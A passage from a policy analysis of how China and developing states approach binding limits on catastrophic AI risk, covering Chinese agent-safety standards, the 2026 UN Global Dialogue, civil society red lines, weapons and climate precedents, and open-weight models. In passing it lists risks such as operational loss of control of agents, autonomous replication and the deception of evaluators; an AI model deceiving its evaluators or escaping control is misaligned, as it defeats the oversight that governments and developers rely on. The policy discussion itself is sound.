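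Newer measures still fall short of the scientists' position. A national standard with basic safety requirements for generative AI services took effect in November 2025, but it is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The AI export controls China introduced in October 2026 may bind companies more tightly, but they apply only to what leaves the country and don't limit what laboratories may build.

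The policy on AI agents that the CAC and two other agencies issued in May 2026 comes closer to the scientists' concerns. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk, leaves the final decision to users, and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. A company can meet this last requirement by improving a little each year, without ever reaching a point at which it has to stop.

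The best test will be a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which China had begun drafting by September 2026. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an earlier TC260 report on threats from agents, which the drafters may draw on. TC260 concentrated on everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A similar standard would make part of the scientists' position on loss of control binding, but it would probably not cover pathogens or chemical weapons.

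Three details of the final text would show how far the state has moved toward the scientists' position: whether it names a behaviour that rules out release, whether it covers agents that a company uses only internally, and whether someone other than the developer does the testing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. These changes would affect developing states even without a treaty, because many of the agents they buy will come from companies that have to meet the Chinese standard at home.

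## What do developing states ask for when AI limits are discussed?

Many developing states will soon use AI agents built to Chinese standards, but few of their governments have said what those standards should forbid. They have been much clearer about what they want from AI. Some of the most quoted evidence of this comes from the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the General Assembly's forum for all 193 member states, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

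### What the consultation measured

Before the Dialogue, the organisers invited written views from governments, organisations and individuals, and received 1,532 submissions, according to the UN's *FAQ*. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (ITU, 2026), a press release from the UN telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call this a split and ask how governance bodies should prioritise the two.

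It would be easy to conclude that the governments of poor countries care less about safety, but the ranking can't support that. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), one of the submissions, reproduces the question. The form listed seven themes:

- AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy
- capacity-building
- AI's wider effects, from the economy and ethics to culture and language
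- making different countries' governance approaches compatible
- human rights
- human oversight of AI, with transparency and accountability
- open-source software, data and models.

Submitters could select up to four themes and did not have to rank them. ITU does not explain how it turned the answers into a ranking. Presumably officials counted how many submitters in each group ticked each theme. If so, a very small gap could decide which theme came first. For example, if 80 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 78 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though nearly as many governments considered safety urgent. A tick is also fairly weak evidence of a submitter's priorities, because someone who chose four themes at random would still tick any given theme 57% of the time.

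ITU gives no figures for any group and counts all governments together, so the ranking doesn't show whether developing states chose capacity-building more often than rich ones. The UN has put the submissions online, and a researcher could find out by sorting the governments' answers by national income.

Governments can have sent only a small share of the submissions, since one from each of the 193 member states would make up about 13% of the total. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. Putting safety first was therefore probably not just a rich-country view, although the people who did so may have been concentrated outside those two regions.

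### Why a priority is not a limit

Even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence of where a government would set a limit, because the form asked for priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", meaning what the submitter plans to work on. A ministry in Lesotho can train its own staff but can do almost nothing about a training run in California or Hangzhou, so it would be sensible to tick capacity-building even if it wanted every such run to stop.

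The Global South Alliance's form shows how misleading the ticks can be. The Alliance, a network of 26 civil society organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, did not tick capacity-building as one of its four themes, yet elsewhere on the form it asked for funding and a capacity-building roadmap. It did tick safety, but explained that for the Global South this must include democratic oversight and public accountability. It also wanted the Dialogue to focus more on existing harms, such as the exploitation of data workers, and less on "hypothetical future risks". Counting its safety tick as support for a threshold on loss of control would therefore be a mistake.

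The categories are also a problem because "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers everything from deepfakes to engineered pathogens, and a government worried about loss of control might reasonably have ticked "human oversight" instead. The UN later sorted the seven themes into four clusters for the Geneva discussions and put open AI models with capacity-building rather than with safety. Under that scheme, a request for open models counts as a development request, even if the models would be dangerous to publish.

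### What the Dialogue produced on red lines

Catastrophic harm was at least on the meeting's agenda. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed the meeting with the question of whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. On the first morning, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. Such baselines could include a threshold for catastrophic risk, but he did not propose one.

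Guterres also named red lines as a priority, but his were about human rights, unlike those that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. Under his, AI must not take away people's dignity or entrench discrimination, and humans must make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. A model that helped somebody design a pathogen would not clearly cross any of these lines, so diplomats who say they support "the Secretary-General's red lines" have not committed to limiting catastrophic capabilities.

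The nearest thing to an outcome is a summary by the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
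- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights matter throughout AI's life cycle, and in particular the protection of children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions red lines or catastrophic risk. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, picks out much the same recurring themes from the full summary.

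This is fairly weak evidence of what any one government thinks. The UN describes the four areas as the co-chairs' own observations and says that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and a demand from a dozen of them would not count as convergence. The omission does suggest that no broad agreement on catastrophic limits had formed by July.

Delegates had already heard about the danger. The week before, the UN's scientific panel, whose members serve independently of governments, had warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. But the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise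 the evidence, so the panel gave governments no draft threshold to accept or reject.

### What individual governments want

Costa Rica made one of the more specific proposals in Geneva. It suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Chatham House thinks this could consist of shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and evaluation methods that work in several languages.

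None of this would restrict a developer, but it would make a later limit much easier to write. If Costa Rica and Kenya both put models that can help a novice obtain a pathogen in their highest risk class, a future agreement could refer to that class. At present, they might sign the same sentence about "unacceptable risk" but interpret it differently.

El Salvador's most prominent statement came from López, who opened the Dialogue as co-chair. She asked for a balance between innovation and responsibility, and between global decisions and national realities. She also said that taking part effectively requires skills, infrastructure, talent, money and institutions as well as a place in the discussions. She was speaking partly for the whole process, so it would be a mistake to read much into what she left out.

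Brazil's priorities show in its national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Chatham House presents these projects as a way for countries to depend less on the AI superpowers. The policy concerns who can build AI and doesn't address which kinds of AI should be off limits to everyone.

India comes closer to stating a general attitude to limits. Its national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 favour responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, all else being equal, so in effect anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. The guidelines don't rule out a threshold for catastrophic risk, since all else is not equal when a model could help kill thousands of people. But India would probably want strong evidence of the danger first.

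Rwanda has chosen to work with the companies that a threshold would restrict. A few days before the Dialogue, its president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission with the heads of ITU and the American software company Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues count roughly 44 members, including the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The commission could give African leaders a direct way to question developers about safety, although nothing so far suggests this was why they joined.

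Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have gone furthest towards a position on limits, by supporting the Finnish president's declaration of September 2026. The declaration calls for mandatory, independent testing, which would make limits firmer and easier to check, but it does not specify a test result that would oblige a developer to stop. Kenya also has more contact with this work than most developing states because it was a founding member of an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024.

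These governments disagree about many things, including how closely to work with American companies and how much to trust innovation, but none of the positions above includes a catastrophic threshold.

### What groups of states have agreed

Joint texts are limited evidence of China's influence because China took part in negotiating most of them. It belongs to BRICS, whose leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose leaders issued the Tianjin Declaration that September. Both groups work by consensus, so both texts needed China's agreement.

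The leaders in Rio wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed development and national sovereignty. The leaders in Tianjin affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, in wording very close to that of China's 2023 Initiative. The similarity suggests that China drafted it, although few governments would have opposed a principle that promises them all equal rights.

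At a summit in Havana in September 2023, a month before the Initiative, leaders of the G77 and China adopted a text rejecting technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. The complaint about access therefore predates China's current offer. But China was a party to the Havana text, so it doesn't show what the G77 would have written alone.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, is better evidence on that point, since China has no vote in the African Union. The strategy includes a section on minimising risks, but it is mainly a plan for using AI to develop the continent. African governments seem to have put development first for their own reasons, which makes it less likely that China's diplomacy created this view, though it may well have strengthened it.

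The New Delhi declaration, from India's February 2026 AI summit, had the widest support of these texts. The United States and China both endorsed it, which was possible partly because it is voluntary. None of the five texts sets a capability or behaviour at which a developer must stop. They are mostly about sharing AI's benefits, and the parts on risk let each government decide how much risk to accept.

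### The South Centre's requests

The fullest short list of what developing states want comes from the South Centre, a Geneva research and policy organisation that belongs to developing countries, including China. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and makes seven requests:

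- stronger governance of training data, with each country controlling its own data as a sovereign resource
- more finance for AI infrastructure, including a Global Fund on AI
- more capacity-building partnerships, including between developing countries
- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology
- promotion of open-source AI
- rules that are compatible across countries but not uniform
- a substantive part for developing countries in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

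The request on technology goes further than the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which lets the owner of a technology refuse to transfer it. The South Centre does not discuss how to handle technology that could help somebody build a weapon. A government negotiating a limit on catastrophic AI risks would have to write an exception for such technology, and some developing states might suspect that rich countries would apply it too broadly.

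The sixth request, the South Centre's call to preserve "policy space", could also weaken a limit. Policy space means each government's freedom to choose rules that fit local conditions. That freedom is reasonable for AI in schools or hospitals, where countries differ, but it is a poor fit for a model that can design a pathogen, because an outbreak that starts in the country with the loosest rule will spread to others. The South Centre does not draw this distinction.

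The statement is more helpful on checking, because the South Centre wants developing countries to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". An evaluator in Nairobi or Dhaka could catch a failure that testers in San Francisco missed, such as a model refusing a dangerous request in English but answering it in Bengali. Several requests that ITU's ranking would count as capacity-building could therefore support a limit if donors funded testing as well as data centres.

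It is not clear that they will. Guterres told the Dialogue that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building and that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity a "rounding error" next to private spending on AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars last year. A UNESCO official told the second day's session, in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, that the UN's AI portfolio was dominated by 508 tools and 498 research products, with comparatively little training.

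If the UN fund gets money, governments will have another source of the help that China offers, and less reason to adopt China's position on safety to get it.

### Red lines from civil society

Civil society groups in developing countries are much more willing than their governments to say what AI must not do. The Global South Alliance wanted the Dialogue to agree on definitions of red lines and on how moratoria on unacceptable systems would work. In July it issued a joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that the two networks want a worldwide moratorium on AI that seriously endangers human rights. Their examples include autonomous weapons, spyware, social scoring and the use of biometrics to recognise people from a distance.

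All four are uses of AI by states or companies against people. Apart from autonomous weapons, they overlap little with the scientists' concerns about models that copy themselves or attack power grids. The two networks share China's complaint about unequal access, but they are not natural allies of Chinese diplomacy because they blame American and Chinese companies alike for dominating AI.

At the end of the month, five civil society coalitions, including these two, called for a catastrophic red line in their response to the Dialogue, published in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to list cases in which prohibition or a moratorium is the right legal response. The cases they proposed included mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

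This is close to the Beijing line on helping with weapons of mass destruction, and neither group said how much help is too much. The coalitions did not include autonomous replication, cyberattacks or the deception of evaluators, but they called their list illustrative, so it could grow. The weapons item may have come from one of the other three coalitions, since it wasn't among the examples in the two networks' own statement, but both networks signed on to it. They also wanted a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Under the usual meaning of that term, governments could act before harm was fully proven, which is stricter than anything the governments above have proposed.

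The coalitions add that governments have already accepted the principle, citing the American resolution that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. It asks states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Developing states have therefore endorsed one kind of red line. But the resolution is not binding, it covers only the use of AI systems and not their development, and each government decides whether its own systems comply.

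Civil society also has a different idea of who should set red lines. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants in one Geneva event wanted them to be based on the knowledge of affected communities. This makes sense for facial recognition, because people who have been wrongly arrested know things about it that its developers don't. It works less well for catastrophes that have not happened yet, such as an AI-designed pandemic. No community has experienced one, so a process that starts from lived experience could overlook the danger until it was too late.

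Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticize governments as well as companies. They object to the assumption, which they find throughout the UN's digital work, that more access to AI is always desirable. They want mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines" for harms that researchers have already documented, and practical tools such as procurement standards to help governments demand accountability. Their position differs sharply from that of the Indian government, which prefers innovation to restraint.

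The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" might bring the two sides together. It comes from environmental law and gives every country duties, but gives some countries heavier ones. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for it mainly as redress for the way the digital economy has treated the South. It could also apply to safety, with the strictest duties falling on countries whose companies train the most capable models. Most developing states could support that without taking on heavy duties themselves, but China could not, because the strictest duties would fall on its own companies.

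### Are there any threshold positions yet?

Most developing states appear to have no position on catastrophic thresholds. A government with such a position could name a capability and say what a developer must do when a model reaches it, and none of the governments or groups discussed here has done both. But some of the 163 delegations in Geneva may have gone further in their speeches than the co-chairs' summary shows, and three governments have since asked for independent testing.

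One likely reason is that they lack the means to form a position. A government needs specialists to judge whether a model's help with a pathogen is trivial or deadly, and the South Centre implicitly admitted that many governments lack such specialists when it requested testing institutions. Another is that these governments would rarely apply a threshold themselves, since the models come from abroad. A third is that hardly anyone has asked them. The UN's consultation form listed seven themes but had no question about where a limit should go.

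These governments have not taken a position on limits, so China, the United States or their own civil society could still persuade them either way. Judging by what they have asked for, they would probably want a real part in writing any limit, help with the testing, and an assurance that the limit would not become a way to keep ordinary AI from them. They would be much more likely to accept a limit on what companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou may train, which could meet all three conditions, than a limit on which models a ministry may download.

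The next chance to find out is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the General Assembly has so far mandated only this one further meeting, although the UN describes the Dialogue as annual. Like the first, it won't be a negotiation, but the organisers usually send out a form beforehand. They could use it to ask each government whether a developer should have to stop when its model can guide a novice to a known pathogen, which would be more informative than another ranking of themes.

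## How did China and developing states line up on limits for other technologies?

Few developing states have said where to set a catastrophic AI threshold, so their record on other dangers may be the best guide to where they would set it. China had a stake in international talks on autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases. In all three, many developing states wanted a stricter limit than China did, and China seems to have changed few of their minds.

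### The votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack a target without a person choosing it. The UN General Assembly has voted on such weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, and then to the full Assembly. The vote totals below come from the UN, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and two reports by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

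| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In October 2026 the committee voted for a fourth time, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number of states in favour has varied more because of attendance than because states changed position, since no more than 18 states voted against or abstained in any vote in the table.

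China abstained in the committee in November 2023, as Computer Weekly reports, and again in the Assembly in December 2025. India voted against the first resolution but did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 one. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa did not oppose or abstain on either resolution. In the 2023 debate, Egypt argued that algorithms must never fully control a decision to kill.

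The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the 13 states that voted against the resolution or abstained in December 2025. Apart from China, only six of them belong to the G77: Burundi and North Korea voted against, while Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. At most 16 UN members missed the vote, so at least 110 of the other G77 members must have voted in favour. Of the 36 states known to have signed the WAICO agreement with China since then, Belarus and Russia voted against the resolution, Iran and Nicaragua abstained, and the other 32 supported it or were absent.

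A vote in favour committed states to little. Human Rights Watch says the 2024 resolution set up informal talks rather than treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed negotiating. In 2025, the Assembly asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish a list of possible treaty elements "with a view to future negotiations".

Many developing states had already taken a stricter line than China on their own. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, and West African governments did the same in Freetown in April 2024. Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, had called for a ban as early as 2013.

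### What China would ban

China does say that it wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told the UN's expert group in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough force to kill.
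- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China says the definition should include these five characteristics but need not be limited to them. On the natural reading, the ban applies only to weapons that have all five. For example, a drone might patrol a border for a week and shoot anyone its software classifies as a fighter, without a person approving any of the killings. It would fall outside the definition if its operators could call it back, or if its software didn't learn during the mission.

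Critics say this covers almost nothing. Armies have little use for a weapon they can't stop and that attacks their own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so a ban would add little even if somebody built one. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, has called China's position strategic ambiguity, because it lets China endorse a ban while its armed forces continue to develop autonomous systems.

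China argues that states must first agree on what they are banning, and that a loose definition could cover ordinary automated weapons. It has also warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might hold back AI. The concern about loose definitions has some merit, since missile defences already fire faster than a person could decide, but a ban could exempt those systems by name. China's definition, which requires all five characteristics, would also exempt most of the weapons that worry other governments. An AI threshold could have the same defect. If China agreed to prohibit only models that are beyond all human control, deceptive and capable of mass killing, a model with just two of these properties would remain legal.

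### The Geneva talks

The weapons convention the Assembly referred to is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. Its expert group reached consensus among 128 states in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners wanted the November review conference to turn the group's "elements for an instrument" into a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

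Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations but did not succeed. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

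In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists blame Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. China did not need to block it while those two were doing so, so it is hard to know how far China would have gone. The consensus rule, which China also recommends for AI governance, let a few military powers hold back more than 160 states.

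### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. When the General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, China abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China and every other nuclear-armed state stayed away from the talks. The treaty passed on 7 July 2017 with the votes of 122 states, most of them developing countries. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. A year later, China and the other four permanent members of the Security Council jointly announced that they would not sign it.

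China argues that disarmament should go step by step and that the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, should cut first. It also points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which none of the other four has made. China did not persuade its neighbours Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which have all ratified the treaty and have since signed the WAICO agreement.

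Developing states gave up very little by ratifying the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, because they had already promised not to acquire such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They also had reasons to want a ban. A nuclear war could starve countries that had no part in it, and Kazakhstan had victims of Soviet tests on its territory. By October 2025, the United Nations counted 95 signatories and 74 parties to the ban treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty's limits are strict and broad, but they do not bind the states whose behaviour it is meant to change.

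China has been more flexible about AI in nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, but China did not. A year later, 75 states made a similar demand at the first review conference of the prohibition treaty, as ETV Bharat reports. All nine nuclear-armed states, including China, stayed away.

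China sometimes votes against nuclear resolutions that most developing states support. In 2025, only China, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia opposed a Japanese-led resolution on nuclear abolition, which passed with 147 votes. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the 2026 version got 150 votes in committee and that China again voted against it, along with six other states.

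### Copenhagen and 1.5°C

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, governments negotiated what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Small island states wanted to hold warming to 1.5°C because they expected rising seas to make some of their territory uninhabitable at 2°C. More than 100 countries, including many of the poorest, came to support the 1.5°C limit.

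The G77 split publicly in the first week. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, proposed a new binding protocol that would eventually have put obligations on large developing economies too. Other island states and several African states supported it, while China, India and Saudi Arabia objected.

On the last day, about two dozen leaders tried to draft a short accord. In the best-known account, published in the *Guardian*, Mark Lynas, a British writer who was in the room with the Maldives' delegation, wrote that China's negotiator insisted on removing the 1.5°C goal, a target to halve global emissions by 2050, and even a target for rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80%. Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, also accused China of vetoing the two emissions targets.

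The target China objected to was for other countries, but the two targets together implied one for developing states. Suppose rich and developing countries each emit 50 units. Halving the total leaves 50, and if rich countries cut their emissions by 80%, they emit 10. That leaves 40 for developing countries, a cut of a fifth, although their populations were growing and many of their people had no electricity.

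Martin Khor, then head of the South Centre, made much the same argument in China's defence. He blamed the Danish hosts for holding a small leaders' meeting outside the UN process. Others blamed the United States, whose offer was modest. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called Miliband's accusation a scheme to avoid rich countries' obligations and sow discord among developing ones. Premier Wen Jiabao later said that nobody had properly notified him of a leaders' meeting the night before. China had also brought its own target, to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% by 2020.

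*Der Spiegel* later obtained recordings of the leaders' meeting in which the Chinese negotiator rejects the target of halving global emissions and India also resists it. It is therefore fairly safe to say that China kept the target out of the agreement, with India's help. It is harder to say whether China was protecting poor countries' growth or mainly its own, because the two interests largely coincided at that point, though Tuvalu's interests differed from China's.

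The final accord recognised 2°C and mentioned 1.5°C only as a goal to consider in a later review. China also resisted outside verification of its emissions cuts, and the parties settled on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. Tuvalu, Sudan, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela objected to the accord, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. China had helped weaken the text but could not make the rest of the G77 accept it. The island states kept pressing for a 1.5°C limit, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement all governments, including China's, agreed to pursue efforts towards it.

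### Did the bloc change anyone's vote?

| Limit | Who wanted it stricter | What it would cost them | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Most of the G77, many European states | Little, since few of them build such weapons | Abstained, proposed a very narrow ban |
| Nuclear weapons | 122 states, mostly developing | Little, since they had already renounced them | Stayed away, refused to sign |
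| Warming | Small islands, many of the poorest states | Fairly little, since they emit little | Resisted global emissions targets |

Developing states generally took the stricter position when they would bear the harm and had little to give up, but not when they had more to lose. India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, kept its nuclear arsenal and resisted emissions targets at Copenhagen. India is a rival of China and did not need Beijing to persuade it. Brazil and South Africa, which have large coal, oil or farming industries, negotiated alongside China and India at Copenhagen, but both supported the nuclear ban. A government's own stake in a technology predicts its position much better than its membership of a group with China.

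Military alliances seem to change votes. Nearly all NATO members refused to join the nuclear talks because the alliance relies on American nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, the only member to attend, voted against the treaty. China offers most developing states no comparable security guarantee. Its training places and weather-warning system are useful, but a government can lose them without fearing invasion.

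However, China may not have tried very hard to sway votes, which weakens the evidence that it can't. When China abstains on autonomous weapons, it signals to other governments that they can vote as they like. It appears to push much harder when a vote is about its own conduct. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even holding a debate on abuses in Xinjiang, and most of the 19 were African, Asian or Latin American states. If China treated a catastrophic AI threshold as a threat to its national interest, it might get a similar result.

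China can also lead a majority when a limit would mainly constrain the United States. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for early work on a treaty against weapons in outer space, based on a draft from China and Russia. The draft has no inspection system and would not ban ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which China has tested. A coalition can therefore side with China and support a prohibition that may be nearly impossible to verify.

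### Why AI may be different

Nearly all developing states want AI, whereas hardly any want nuclear or autonomous weapons. At the Copenhagen climate talks they wanted cheap energy, which they could in principle get without the emissions. Separating an AI model's useful capabilities from its dangerous ones is much harder. A model that can find software flaws could help a bank in Nairobi repair its systems, but it could also help a gang break into them.

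Civilian nuclear power is therefore a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons but kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Brazil and Egypt both supported the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, yet neither has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities. Both objected to taking on more obligations while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

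Recent votes suggest that the same grievance extends to AI. In December 2026 the Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state broadcaster. China's Foreign Ministry used the occasion to condemn technological barriers. The resolution is aimed at export controls, but a government that supports it might also suspect that a catastrophic AI threshold is a new barrier in disguise.

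A month earlier, an Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a few companies and states monopolising AI. Even if every vote in favour came from the G77, more than 50 of its members did not vote for it. Many of those governments had sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which the United States also supported. These states want AI, but they don't follow whichever great power offers it, and some seem to dislike being made to choose.

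Money could matter more in negotiations over AI limits than it did in those over weapons. The Copenhagen accord included a promise of $30 billion in climate finance over three years and a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, who spoke for the African states, had supported a deal built around such finance, which angered some other African negotiators. The United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador after they opposed the accord. China or the United States could put similar pressure on governments negotiating an AI limit by attaching conditions to donated computing power.

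The harm from AI is also less visible so far. Kazakhstan could point to people who had been sick since the Soviet nuclear tests, and Tuvalu to seawater coming up through the ground. No country has yet suffered an AI catastrophe, so a minister who gives up a useful model to prevent one must justify a definite loss to voters by pointing to a disaster that might never happen. An accident that killed people in a developing country might change this quickly.

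## Would a limit on releasing model weights divide China from the states it supplies?

Developing states could support strict limits on nuclear and autonomous weapons partly because most of them had little to give up. But they use open-weight models, which are a large part of what China supplies in practice, and a release limit based on catastrophic risk would block the most capable ones. Such a limit would probably be the hardest test for a coalition built on access to AI.

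### Who relies on the models

Nobody knows how many people in developing states use Chinese open-weight models, because people can run downloaded copies without telling anyone. The evidence is mostly indirect. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that losing such models could devastate start-ups and research institutions that chose them over American products. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. India has not signed the WAICO agreement, so its use of these models shows that they have spread beyond China's closest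 partners in AI diplomacy.

Not every Chinese model is popular. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that in the first month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The American model therefore had more than twice as many as R1, so developing states have had at least one alternative. Webster (2026) exaggerates a little when he writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American companies keep even their trailing models closed.

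Chinese models are also cheap to use. On test tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. Those prices are for sending requests to a model hosted on someone else's computers. Anyone who downloads the weights has to pay for hardware instead, and Webster points out that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of it. Many small states would therefore have to use a smaller model or rent time on a bigger one, even if they were allowed to download both.

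### How dangerous the models are

Britain's AI Security Institute compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed ones in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

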